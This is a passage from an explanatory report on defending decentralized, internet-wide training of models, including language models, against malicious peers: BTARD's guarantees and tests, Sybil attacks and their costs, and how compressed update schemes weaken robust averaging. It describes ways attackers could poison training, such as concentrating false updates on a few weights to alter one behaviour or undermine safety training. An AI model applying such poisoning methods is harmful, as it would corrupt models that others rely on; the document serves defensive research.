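Gorbunov and colleagues prove that training with BTARD can reach any chosen accuracy despite attackers, and that for high enough accuracy it takes about as many steps as training without attackers. They show that the total harm is finite, because each attacker can break the protocol only about n/m times on average before a ban, and CenteredClip or the distance check limits the harm in any one step. To bring the gradient down to length ε, training needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴ to average out ordinary gradient noise, and the attacks add a number proportional to 1/ε². Halving ε multiplies the first number by 16 and the second by only four, so noise accounts for nearly all the steps when ε is small enough.

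Banning a peer carries information from one step to the next, so it avoids the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for rules that use only information from the current step.

The proof covers much milder conditions than the experiments. It holds only if attackers make up at most a tenth of the peers computing gradients, but the experiments had 7 attackers among 16 peers and 31 among 64. Neither of the proof's two versions quite matches the tested system, which used a fixed clipping radius. In one version, every peer knows how many attackers are active at each step, which Gorbunov and colleagues admit is unrealistic. In the other, nobody knows, and the peers use a plain average without clipping, relying on the distance check and the bans.

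BTARD's main proof assumes that very large gradient errors are rare, which Gorbunov and colleagues note is unrealistic for BERT, an early language model. For such cases they analyse a variant that also clips gradients, but they prove convergence only for convex losses, which have a single valley. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the case for using BTARD on language models rests on experiments.

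### Experiments and overhead

In the first tests, sixteen peers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, each processing eight images per step. Seven of them worked honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others had banned them. The researchers repeated each test five times.

The researchers tried both attacks from the previous section, the small coordinated shifts of Baruch and colleagues and inner product manipulation, and four cruder ones. In the cruder attacks, attackers sent their true gradients reversed, large vectors in a shared random direction, gradients computed from wrong labels, or true gradients that were 1,000 steps old. The researchers multiplied the reversed and random vectors by 1,000. Vectors that large are easy to detect and reject, but the researchers left them in to test the clipping.

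With strong clipping, which affected almost half of the vectors even in normal training, one validator was enough to restore accuracy after every attack except that of Baruch and colleagues, which required two. Weak clipping, which affected almost no vectors in normal training, was least effective against the enormous vectors. Plain all-reduce, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, and the original CenteredClip with a trusted server all failed against most of the attacks. With three attackers instead of seven, one validator was enough at either clipping strength.

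BTARD reduced accuracy little, if at all, when there were no attackers. The unprotected setup was tuned to reach 93.5 per cent accuracy. BTARD with strong clipping finished 0.6 per cent below plain all-reduce, and with weak clipping it finished 0.1 per cent above. The coordinate-wise median failed to train the model even without an attack.

The researchers then trained ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million weights, on text from Wikipedia. They chose it partly because its layers share weights, so there is less data to send. Each run took two to three days on sixteen rented cloud machines with one GPU each. Seven of the machines attacked, starting at step 1,000 or 5,000, with one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but it came back down much faster than it would have in a fresh run. Without attacks, the loss was at most 1.3 per cent higher than with plain all-reduce.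 The tests left out inner product manipulation and the attack that had required two validators, because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce at every step to coordinate. The second of these had given BTARD the most trouble on images.

In the largest test, which used four validators, 31 of 64 machines attacked the same model. The researchers ran the test once for each of two attacks. The harm from reversed gradients peaked about 20 steps in, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150 steps.

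The overhead on these machines was small. A full training step with 16 peers took 28.6 seconds on average. On separate hardware, 10 passes of CenteredClip took 0.60 seconds on a CPU and 0.06 on a GPU, and 20 passes took 0.94 and 0.09. Gorbunov and colleagues put the worst case on a CPU at under 3 per cent of the step in normal training and under 4 per cent during an attack. Stopping CenteredClip early to save time reduced the final accuracy of the image classifier. The draw and the checks can run while peers compute their next gradients, which leaves two points per step when all peers must wait for one another. Validation adds more overhead, using one sixteenth of all computing power with one validator among 16 peers and one eighth with two.

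The paper gives the network speed as one gibibyte per second, over 80 times that of a 100-megabit home connection. The experiments therefore provide much more evidence about BTARD's resistance to attack than about whether volunteers could run it from home.

### What recomputation requires

Besides the shared data, a validator needs the complete model with exactly the weights the target used. This rules out peers whose GPUs can't hold the model and makes BTARD unsuitable for a pipeline in which each peer has only a few layers.

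The arithmetic must be reproducible as well. If two honest GPUs round the last decimal place differently, the recomputed gradient has a different hash and the other peers ban an honest one. Peers must also exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary all-reduce. If they trained alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges, a validator would have to repeat all of those steps to check one update.

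Above all, the model has to be able to recover, because attackers always get some false gradients in before they are banned, and BTARD does not undo them. In the experiments, further training repaired the visible damage, but the researchers measured only accuracy and loss, which would not reveal a backdoor. The proof also depends on bans being final. Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that in an open run, a banned attacker can earn its way back in under a new name and attack again.

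### Later uses

Three of BTARD's four authors soon helped run a volunteer project to train a model that turns text into images, described in *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022). The model did as much computation as one with 1.1 billion weights, but it shared weights between layers and so stored only about an eighth as many. Over two and a half months, 37 volunteers from outside the team each contributed for at least ten minutes. The organisers name two defences against malicious participants, authenticating people and using robust aggregation, and cite BTARD as an example of the second. Their own volunteers joined through a Hugging Face group that authenticated them, and the organisers followed Diskin and colleagues' training procedure. Nothing in their account indicates that BTARD was running.

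Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities*, extend random checks to problems where one part of a system minimises a quantity that another part maximises, as when an image generator trains against a detector of fakes. They prove that training with these checks can reach any desired accuracy without large batches, whereas their methods that rely on robust averaging alone stop short of the solution unless the batches grow. Their setting has a central server and requires all peers to draw on the same data.

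*VeriLLM* (2025) also uses commitment followed by a random challenge, but for running language models rather than training them. Machines commit to the internal values they computed while generating text, and a random draw then decides which values to check. Checking takes only about 1 per cent of the original work, because a model has to write its text one token at a time but a checker with the finished text can process all of it in a single pass. This shortcut isn't available for gradients, because a training batch already goes through the model in one pass and the validator has to repeat the whole calculation.

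A limited search found no language model with billions of weights trained using BTARD. Later projects have used other methods. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes an open training run for a 72-billion-weight model, in which a validator scores updates by their effect on the loss. *SENTINEL* (2026) covers pipeline training, where peers do not hold the full model that recomputation requires.

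## How can an open run stop one attacker from joining under many names?

Robust averaging and BTARD both need attackers to make up less than half of the peers, but a run can only count identities. Online, an identity is usually a pair of cryptographic keys, which any computer can generate in a fraction of a second. In a *Sybil attack*, one attacker joins under many identities. If 100 honest volunteers join once each and an attacker joins under 101 names, the attacker has a majority and the guarantees no longer hold.

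Free identities also let an attacker abuse BTARD's penalties. An attacker with spare names could use ELIMINATE to remove every honest volunteer, giving up one name for each, or could halt training with endless false accusations.

Inspecting updates more closely does not solve the problem. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes tests in which fake participants joined hospitals training a shared model. Robust rules held up against a minority of fakes, but three defences failed when fakes made up 50 and 60 per cent of participants. Another defence, which ignored participants whose past updates were too similar, worked even at 60 per cent. It failed once the researchers added different random noise to each fake's updates, because the fakes then resembled one another less than the honest hospitals did, whose updates shared real medical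 patterns.

### Why strangers are hard to count

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argues that a large network cannot reliably stop one attacker from joining under many names unless a central authority vouches for each identity. Two remote strangers can directly prove that they are different only by doing something together that one of them could not do alone. A network can therefore test newcomers by making them use computing power, storage or bandwidth, but Douceur proves that such tests have severe limits.

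An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the network admits can pass as ρ participants. If a run has to accept laptops, a server 20 times as fast as a laptop can pass as 20 volunteers. The network must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise one machine can solve puzzles under one name after another, with no limit on the number of names.

Letting members vouch for newcomers makes it easier for one attacker to join under many names. If a network accepts anyone whom three members vouch for, three colluding members can admit an unlimited number of fakes. Even a single weak machine can exploit vouching if members test newcomers at different times. With 90 honest members, it could pass three members' tests under one name, three other members' tests under a second name, and so on, until it had 30 accepted identities.

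Since a run cannot count people, it has to make identities expensive by tying them to something scarce.

### Approval by an organiser

An allowlist ties identities to reputation. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the problem. But someone must ensure that each applicant gets only one identity, which in practice means a manual or in-person check, and must detect lost or stolen identities. The Hugging Face usernames on the Bengali run's allowlist are easy to create, so the protection depended on how much the moderators knew about the person behind each one. Checking people this way is manageable for 40 volunteers but would be slow for 40,000, and an allowlist gives the organiser the power to exclude people.

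### Probation in BTARD

BTARD can tie identities to computing power. Gorbunov and colleagues propose that newcomers start out untrusted. They compute gradients and publish hashes like everyone else, but the other peers leave the newcomers' gradients out of the average. Untrusted peers cannot average slices or act as validators. Randomly drawn validators check their work from time to time, and a newcomer becomes trusted after T approved checks with no missed steps. After that, a single missing or false hash gets it banned. To prevent flooding, the run handles at most half as many untrusted peers as trusted ones, and the rest wait in a queue.

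Because the work never stops, an attacker cannot get one identity accepted and then reuse the same machine for the next. It could try to share one GPU between two identities, computing the gradient for the first with probability p and for the second otherwise, and filling the gaps with random hashes. The expected number of identities that pass all T checks is then

p^T + (1 − p)^T

With an even split and T = 10, this is 0.002, compared with 1 if the GPU works for only one identity. The attacker therefore does best by running each identity honestly, so the number of trusted identities it can have depends on its computing power.

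A dishonest validator can gain slightly by approving its target without doing the work and using the time saved to support another identity. With 10 validators among 200 peers, 95 machines could support about 100 identities this way. The attackers' share of computing power therefore has to stay slightly below half. The convergence proof from the previous section does not cover any of this.

### What it costs to buy a share

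Suppose a run has 100 honest, trusted peers with identical machines, and an attacker can rent the same machine for $1 an hour. Each step takes 30 seconds, and in each step 10 validators check one peer each. Newcomers need 100 approved checks. These figures are made up, although the step time is close to that in the BTARD language-model tests.

With n peers, each has a 10/n chance of being checked in a given step, so probation takes about 100 × n / 10 = 10n steps, or n/12 hours at 30 seconds per step.

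| Attacker's share | Machines to rent | Time until trusted | Rent until trusted | Rent per hour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 12 | 9 hours | $112 | $12 |
| 25.4% | 34 | 11 hours | $380 | $34 |
| 33.3% | 50 | 12.5 hours | $625 | $50 |
| 50.2% | 101 | 29 hours | $2,317 | $101 |

An attacker needs longer to gain a majority because the run accepts only 50 untrusted peers at first. The attacker's other 51 peers have to wait until the first 50 are trusted, and the attacker keeps paying for those 50 in the meantime.

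Returning after a ban is cheap too. With 12 attackers, a banned machine can come back under a new name after about nine hours, which costs $9. If it then attacks at every step, an honest validator catches it after about a dozen steps, or six minutes. In general, an attacker has to compute roughly T honest gradients for every false one, so a longer probation makes repeated attacks rarer. But attackers can also wait until all their machines are trusted and then attack together. Renting 12 machines for a month would cost $8,640 and allow such an attack about every nine and a half hours.

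Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making probation long enough for the model to recover from one attack and make some progress before the next. In their main experiments, a tenth of the total training time was more than three times the longest recovery time. When about a fifth of the peers were malicious, 1 per cent of the total training time was enough. Because banned attackers can keep returning, the total harm no longer has a fixed limit.

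### Why churn helps the attacker

When volunteers come and go, a new identity could belong to a new volunteer or to someone banned an hour ago. A ban therefore sets an attacker back only by the resources needed to join again. Requiring more resources also makes joining harder for honest newcomers, who keep arriving as others leave. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) analyses this trade-off for networks in general by comparing the resources that honest participants and attackers use to join as honest participants come and go.

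BTARD's probation is especially hard on part-time volunteers because it allows no missed steps. In the example, probation takes more than nine hours, so someone who lends a computer for eight hours every evening would never become trusted, whereas the attacker's rented machines can run all night.

The attacker's share can also rise without any new machines if honest volunteers go offline. Suppose the attacker controls 50 of 150 trusted peers, which is a third. If 51 of the 100 honest volunteers switch off their computers at night, the attacker has 50 of the remaining 99, a majority. A run that needs attackers to stay below half has to meet that condition even when the fewest honest volunteers are online.

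### Attackers with more computing power than the volunteers

Probation keeps an attacker's influence roughly proportional to its computing power, so someone with one GPU can't pose as a thousand volunteers. It doesn't protect the run from an attacker who has a thousand GPUs. An attacker that can do more work than all the honest volunteers together can get a majority under any rule that grants influence for work. Increasing T makes the attacker wait longer but doesn't change its final share.

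The risk depends on who might want to attack. In the example, holding a majority costs $101 an hour, which many companies and some individuals could afford. Requiring each peer to have a server with several data-centre GPUs multiplies the attacker's rent, but also the cost of being an honest volunteer. A project that attracts more honest computing power is harder to take over. A small project running on home computers may have little protection from anyone with access to a data centre.

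### Fees, deposits and stake

A registration fee can serve the same purpose. Bittensor, the blockchain that coordinated the training in *Covenant-72B*, consists of subnets that each pay participants for a particular kind of work. Participants pay a fee to register on a subnet. By default, each registration raises that subnet's fee by 26 per cent, and the fee halves every 360 blocks (batches of transactions), according to Bittensor's *Registration burn*. The fee can range from 0.0005 to 100 TAO, Bittensor's currency.

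With these defaults, registering many names is expensive only if the attacker does it quickly. On an idle subnet at the minimum price, 50 registrations in quick succession would cost about 200 TAO. But three registrations almost exactly double the price (1.26³ ≈ 2), so an attacker who registers three names per halving period starts each period at the minimum again. It could register 50 names in 17 periods for about 0.03 TAO. Subnet owners can set a higher minimum, and on a busy subnet other applicants keep the price up.

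Bittensor also limits the number of places in each subnet. Learn Bittensor's *Mining in Bittensor* gives a typical total of 256, including up to 64 for validators. When a subnet is full, each new registration evicts the lowest-ranked participant, though newcomers are protected for a time. The limit caps the number of fake identities, but an attacker could use new registrations to push out honest peers with weak hardware.

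A joining fee does not deter a peer from cheating once the peer has paid it. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes an alternative in which the subnet locks part of the price as a deposit. If the price is 10 TAO and the subnet locks 80 per cent, a newcomer loses 2 TAO and recovers the other 8 as it earns rewards. When validators conclude that a peer is cheating, they stop scoring it, so it earns nothing and its deposit stays locked. To join again under a new name, it must pay the full price. According to Taostats' *Miner collateral*, the feature is live but off unless a subnet's owner switches it on.

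At the same price, a deposit deters cheats less than a fee does. In one of Bittensor's examples, a subnet charges 10 TAO and locks 90 per cent of it. A cheat breaks even after earning about 8.3 TAO, because part of the deposit has come back by then. With an ordinary fee, the cheat would have to earn 10. But honest peers get most of a deposit back, so a subnet can charge a much higher price without driving them away.

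*Stake* is money that participants put at risk in return for influence. Influence depends on the amount of money, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting it among ten names. In Gauntlet's first live run, described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), the validator with the most stake published the list of peers whose updates counted. This prevents an attacker from outvoting the others with many fake validators, but a rich enough attacker could buy the top position.

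Gauntlet's payment rule is also meant to make splitting unprofitable for ordinary peers. It pays each peer in proportion to the square of its score, measured from the lowest score. If ten GPUs working as one peer score ten times as high as a single GPU, they earn ten times as much as they would as ten separate peers. For those ten GPUs, pooling earns more than splitting only if the combined score is more than √10, or about 3.2, times the score of one GPU. Payment is not the priority for an attacker who wants to control the model. The run averaged contributions from the 15 top-scoring peers with equal weight, so eight identities that scored just high enough to be included would have been a majority.

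All these payments work best against people who are in it for the money. A saboteur can treat them as part of the budget.

### Certified chips

Hardware attestation ties identities to physical chips. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key. The chip proves it is genuine by signing a random challenge from the run, and the run can refuse to admit the same chip twice. Douceur discusses an early system of this kind and points out that it still relies on a trusted authority, the company behind the keys. Attestation also limits identities per chip rather than per person, so an attacker who rents 101 certified machines gets 101 identities. Volunteers whose hardware has no certified key cannot take part.

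### What live runs require

Live runs vary widely in their entry rules. *Covenant-72B* says that two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, admitted only participants on an allowlist. Gauntlet's first run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion weights, required no approval or identification, and Lidin and colleagues say that anyone with an internet connection could contribute. The Covenant run was also open to anyone, through Bittensor's Subnet 3, but it expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre GPUs. This makes each identity expensive if it has to do real work, but it also excludes nearly everyone with a home computer.

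Operators expect Sybil attacks. Bittensor's deposits are meant partly to deter fake identities, and Lidin and colleagues list, as a problem for open runs, that peers may register several times and upload identical updates. Gauntlet assigns each peer different data and tests whether the peer's update reflects that data. This helps against copied updates but not against one person running several machines that all do real work.

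A limited search found no documented case of a Sybil attack damaging a live training run. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because organisers who don't identify participants cannot tell how many people control the peers in a run.

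## What changes when peers send the result of many local steps?

BTARD requires peers to exchange gradients at every step, but none of the internet runs just described did this. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, Psyche Consilience and Gauntlet's first run used DeMo, and the Covenant run used SparseLoCo. These methods let peers train large models over slow connections. They also make a peer's work harder to check, and two of them stop some of the robust rules from working.

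For a model with 72 billion weights, a gradient at two bytes per number takes 144 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit connection would take more than three hours. In the Covenant run, a peer with eight data-centre GPUs completed a training step in about 40 seconds, so sending a gradient after every step would have left it waiting over 99 per cent of the time. To avoid this, peers can send updates less often, send fewer numbers each time, or both.

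### DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo

*DiLoCo* reduces how often peers communicate. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, set out its steps. Peer r starts from the shared weights θ, trains alone for H steps on its own data and arrives at weights θᵣ. Its pseudo-gradient is

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

The peers average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ̄ and then take one *outer step*, which uses a momentum vector m:

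new m = β × m + Δ̄

new θ = θ − α × (Δ̄ + β × new m)

Here α is the outer learning rate and β, a number below 1, sets how long the momentum lasts. With H = 15, peers send a fifteenth as many messages, but each message still contains a number for every weight.

For the local steps, peers usually use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Peers never send these averages to anyone. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* that peers keep them from one round to the next.

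*DeMo*, from Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, keeps the exchange at every step but makes the messages much smaller. Each peer adds its new gradient g to its own momentum M, cuts M into blocks of up to 64 × 64 numbers, and uses a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to rewrite each block as a mixture of wave patterns. It then sends only the k largest coefficients in each block:

M = β × M + g

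q = Top-k(DCT(M))

M = M − inverse DCT(q)

The last line removes what the peer has just sent, so the rest stays in M and can go out later. This is called *error feedback*. The peers combine their coefficients, reverse the transform and move every weight by the same amount η, up or down:

θ = θ − η × sign(inverse DCT(sum of all q))

On a model with about 1.2 billion weights, Peng and colleagues kept 16 of every 4,096 coefficients, which cut traffic from 2,417 megabytes per step to 55. The model scored slightly higher on three standard tests than one trained the ordinary way. Although peers communicate at every step, each peer's momentum M builds up over many steps, so each message still depends on a long private history.

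*SparseLoCo*, which Sarfi and colleagues propose, combines local steps with compression. Each peer adds its pseudo-gradient to an error-feedback buffer e, sends the largest values in each block, and keeps the rest:

e = β × e + Δᵣ

sent = Q(Top-k(e))

e = e − sent

new θ = θ − α × (average of what all peers sent)

Q rounds each value to one of four levels, which takes two bits. Suppose a block has four values, a peer may send only one of them, β is 0.95, and the pseudo-gradient is (1.0, 0.6, 0.1, −0.2) in every round. If we ignore the rounding, the peer sends 1.0 in the first round and keeps the rest. In the second round, β shrinks the leftover 0.6 to 0.57, and the new 0.6 raises it to 1.17. This is now the largest value, so the peer sends it.

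SparseLoCo has no outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues got poor results when they kept DiLoCo's momentum and sent only the largest values. They suspect that the momentum kept pushing along the largest components of old updates. The error-feedback buffer provides a benefit similar to momentum's without this problem.

They compared the methods by having eight peers train a model with 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens. The totals below simply multiply message size by number of messages:

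| Method | Size of each message | Messages per peer | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1,020 MB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

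This is a test by SparseLoCo's own developers, but the savings are too large to depend much on who ran it.

In the Covenant run, peers took 30 local steps per round and sent 64 of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each message was about 2 gigabytes. *Covenant-72B* reports 70 seconds of communication per round, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110. But downloading 19 other peers' messages at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes, so the limits were more likely in megabytes per second, which few home connections could match.

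### Repeating a whole round

A BTARD validator recomputes a single gradient, but to check a pseudo-gradient it would have to rerun all of the peer's local steps for that round. In the Covenant run, this would take 20 minutes on eight B200 GPUs for each update.

Checking need not take a larger share of the run's computing power, since one check per round among 20 peers still takes a twentieth of the work. But catching a cheat takes much longer. With one honest check per round, a cheat among 20 peers would last 20 rounds on average, or about seven hours. In BTARD's language-model tests, with 16 peers and steps of 28.6 seconds, the same calculation gives less than eight minutes. The cheat sends a similar number of false updates in both cases, but with local steps each one replaces 30 steps of training.

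The checker also needs the peer's private state, which consists of AdamW's two averages and the error-feedback buffer, or three numbers per weight. At four bytes each, these numbers take up 864 gigabytes for the Covenant model, over 400 times the size of the update. Sending them over a 100-megabit connection would take 19 hours.

A peer could also lie about this state. Since the buffer is added to the pseudo-gradient, a peer that could choose its buffer after being picked for a check could make almost any false update look correct. To prevent this, peers would have to publish a hash of their state at the end of each round. Even then, a peer could plant harmful values in its buffer during an unchecked round and publish the hash of the altered buffer. If it worked honestly from then on, it would pass every later check while sending out the planted values. Clearing the buffers after every round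 would prevent this attack, but it would also discard the unsent values that make heavy compression workable.

Rounding differences, which could already get an honest peer banned in BTARD, build up over a round. After 30 steps, two honest machines may select different values as the 64 largest. A checker would therefore need either software that makes the arithmetic identical on every machine or a tolerance for small differences, and attackers can avoid detection by keeping their changes within that tolerance.

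A checker could do less computation by repeating only part of a round, as in *proof of learning*, an earlier method that Lidin and colleagues discuss. It could repeat one of the 30 steps if the peer had saved its weights and optimiser state just before that step. This would quickly catch a peer that skipped all the work, but a peer that falsified a single step would pass 29 checks out of 30.

Lidin and colleagues also object in principle to exact recomputation, because a peer may improve on the prescribed work by processing more data than required or finding a better learning rate. A check for identical results would reject the better update. Gauntlet instead scores updates by their effect on the loss.

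### False updates in the outer momentum

In DiLoCo, a false update continues to affect training after the round in which it arrives. Suppose β = 0.9 and a false update adds a vector b to the average. Leaving out the learning rate, the outer step moves the weights by 1.9b in that round, then by 0.81b, 0.73b, 0.66b and so on, for a total of 10b. Even if the other peers ban the attacker at once, 81 per cent of the total movement is still to come. With β = 0.6, the lowest value that Horoi and colleagues tried, the share would be 36 per cent.

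Momentum amplifies false and honest updates by the same factor, so it gives attackers no extra weight. However, a ban alone is not enough, because part of the false message remains in the momentum m. Peers that still have the message can subtract this remainder if they know which message was false, but that does not undo the changes already made to the weights.

DiLoCo applies outer momentum after combining the peers' updates, so this momentum, unlike the kind that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend as a defence, cannot help a robust rule tell false updates from honest ones. SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, so a false update changes the weights only once.

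### How honest updates drift apart

Robust rules work best when honest vectors resemble one another, and it isn't obvious whether local steps help or hurt. If an honest peer's gradients point in roughly the same direction over 30 local steps, the part they share grows 30-fold, while independent noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps, or about 5.5-fold. Honest updates then differ more in absolute terms but less relative to their length. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) similarly notes that an honest update after several local steps is roughly an average of several gradients and so has less variance.

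But this reasoning depends on the peers' weights staying close together during the round. Each peer computes its next gradient from its own weights, so small differences can grow. In tests where every peer was honest, training still got worse with more local steps and with more peers. Horoi and colleagues attribute the effect of more local steps to the copies diverging further before the peers average them. When Sarfi and colleagues used 50 local steps, DiLoCo's final loss rose from 2.81 with 8 peers to 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training.

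AdamW causes some of the loss in quality. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) points out that each peer rescales its own noisy gradient before averaging, which gives a different result from rescaling the averaged gradient. The results differ even at the first step, when all peers have the same weights and draw on the same data.

The optimisers' private averages also weaken BTARD's assumption that honest peers with shared data differ only by chance. With local steps, each peer's expected update depends partly on its private state, which varies from peer to peer. Honest peers can therefore have somewhat different expected updates, though the differences are probably much smaller than if each peer had its own data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) addresses the drift of honest peers and malicious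 updates together.

### Why the median fails on compressed updates

Compression creates a more basic problem for the robust rules. The following calculation uses the Covenant run's settings but is not from its paper. Each peer sends 64 of every 4,096 values, and up to 20 peers contribute to a round. If peers chose positions independently, the number of peers sending a value for any given position would average

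20 × 64 / 4,096 = 0.3

About 73 per cent of positions would receive no value. A missing value counts as zero, so the median of 20 values can differ from zero only if at least ten peers send a value for the same position. The chance of that is about one in seven trillion for any given position. Even with 72 billion weights, the median would almost certainly be zero everywhere, and the model would learn nothing.

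In practice, honest peers' choices should overlap more than this because they are training the same model. But the median would still discard every position that fewer than ten peers chose. A trimmed mean that drops the five highest and five lowest values would discard every position that fewer than six chose.

Krum can fail in a worse way, by selecting the attackers' vector. Suppose 15 honest peers send vectors of length 1 that share no nonzero positions, and five attackers all send the same length-1 vector, which is nonzero only at other positions. The squared distance between any two different vectors is then 2, and between two attackers' vectors it is 0. Krum scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its 13 nearest vectors, which gives 26 for an honest peer and 18 for an attacker. It outputs the vector with the lowest score, which here is the attackers' vector.

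Taking the median of only the values that peers sent would not help. An attacker would be the only sender at about three-quarters of the positions it chose, so its value would be the median there.

Another solution is to have every peer send values from the same positions. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) tests this against two known attacks. The server announces the positions at each step, so that a trimmed mean has a full set of values to compare. However, if the positions are random, a peer cannot choose to send its largest values. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests without attackers, sending a random 3.12 per cent of the values gave a loss of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for sending the largest values.

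### Limiting the length of each update

Gauntlet's first run and the Covenant run both adjusted the length of each update and then took a plain average. In Gauntlet's first run, the software divided each peer's compressed update by its own length, so all 15 selected updates had length 1 and an attacker gained nothing by sending an enormous vector. Lidin and colleagues expected honest updates to have similar lengths anyway, because all peers trained on random samples from the same data. They report that dividing by length greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine peers and did not slow training in a simulation with only honest peers, but they give no figures.

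The Covenant run scaled updates relative to their *median* length. The paper gives no formula, but the natural reading is

scaled update = update × (median length / its own length)

Rescaling updates using their median length keeps the average at a realistic size, which matters because the Covenant run had no later step to reset that size. If 15 honest updates have lengths near 2 and five attackers send vectors of length 1,000, the median stays near 2 and the attackers' vectors shrink to that length. Attackers can't push the median outside the honest range unless they make up at least half of the contributors.

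Both methods limit how long each peer's update can be but not where it points. The next example is again separate from the papers. Suppose 20 updates all have length 1. Five attackers send the same vector, so their part of the average has length

5 / 20 = 0.25

The 15 honest updates are all at right angles to one another. Their lengths then combine by Pythagoras' theorem, so their part of the average has length

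√15 / 20 = 0.19

A quarter of the peers therefore contribute more than the other three-quarters. Under the same conditions, four attackers would match sixteen honest peers, since each group's contribution would have length 0.2.

Real honest updates point in somewhat similar directions, and even a little similarity changes the result. If the cosine similarity between any two of the 15 honest updates is 0.05 (where 0 means at right angles and 1 means the same direction), the honest part of the average is slightly longer than the attackers' part. If the similarity is 0.3, its length is 0.44. Honest peers may well be more alike than that. In one of Sarfi and colleagues' tests, the momentum that each peer kept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to a shared reference during the first 20 rounds. But those vectors were uncompressed and had built up over several rounds, while a single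 compressed update has fewer positions in common with the others.

An attacker can also concentrate its update on a few positions. Suppose an honest peer spreads its length of 1 evenly over 10,000 values, so that each value is 0.01. An attacker that spreads the same length over only 25 values can make each of them 0.2. At those positions it outweighs 14 honest peers, whose values add up to at most 0.14, when they all send a value and agree. This could suit an attacker that wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest of the model alone. A format that requires a fixed number of values per block makes such concentration harder.

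### The sign step

DeMo's last operation replaces every number in the combined update with +1 or −1. This limits how far the model can move in a step, because every weight changes by exactly η whatever the peers send. Gauntlet's first run used this operation together with the per-peer normalisation.

Taking the signs doesn't stop attackers from choosing the direction of the update. DeMo adds up the peers' contributions before taking the signs, so larger contributions count for more. Without normalisation, a single enormous vector could set every sign. Attackers can still determine the sign of normalised contributions wherever the honest ones nearly cancel. If the honest contributions add up to 0.01 at some weight and the attackers' add up to −0.02, the weight moves the full distance η in the wrong direction. As with inner product manipulation, this probably gets easier late in training.

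The attackers can also repeat this at every step, because the limit applies to each step separately. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their system is still vulnerable to malicious behaviour that its scoring does not detect, and to a single bad update that arrives before the scores can respond. They normalise updates to guard against the most obvious kind of single bad update, one that is too long. But an attack need not depend on length, and *Ghost in the Cloud* reports that one malicious participant can seriously weaken a language model's safety training.

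### Tests with attackers

A limited search found no published experiment that tests robust rules against attackers in language-model training with DiLoCo or SparseLoCo, though one may exist. The closest work covers parts of the problem.

Some of this work is mainly theoretical. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* replaces the plain average with a robust one after several local steps, and analyses the case where only a sample of the peers takes part in each round. *Bant* (2025) extends a defence based on trust scores to local training and finds that convergence worsens in proportion to the length of the round. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) studies the case where peers send compressed messages to a central server and fewer than half of them are malicious.

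*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) reports results for normalisation, but not for local steps. Its method combines momentum with a robust rule and normalises the update. On handwritten digits, with peers holding different data, it reached 86 per cent accuracy under a bit-flipping attack, compared with 77 to 79 per cent for a baseline without normalisation and 82 per cent for one with a decaying learning rate. Under two other attacks, including the mimic attack, all the methods performed about equally well. On a language model under bit flipping, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 10.2 to 10.3 with the new method and 11.7 with the baseline. Normalising updates to a fixed length can therefore help when a robust rule has dealt with the worst vectors. The live runs normalised updates and then took a plain average, which is a weaker defence.

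Horoi and colleagues replaced the average in DiLoCo with other rules to improve training with honest peers. One rule, TIES, drops small values and then, for each weight, averages only the values whose sign matches the weighted majority. This resembles a robust rule because it excludes values that oppose the majority. With eight honest peers, TIES performed about as well as the plain average when it dropped only a tenth of the values, and got worse as it dropped more. Another rule, Iso-C, did better than the version of DiLoCo that uses momentum. It gives equal strength to all the main directions in each layer's combined update. This could stop an attacker from dominating one direction, but it could also amplify a weak malicious one. The experiments included no attackers, so they don't show which effect is larger.

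## Can a contribution be judged by whether it lowers the loss?

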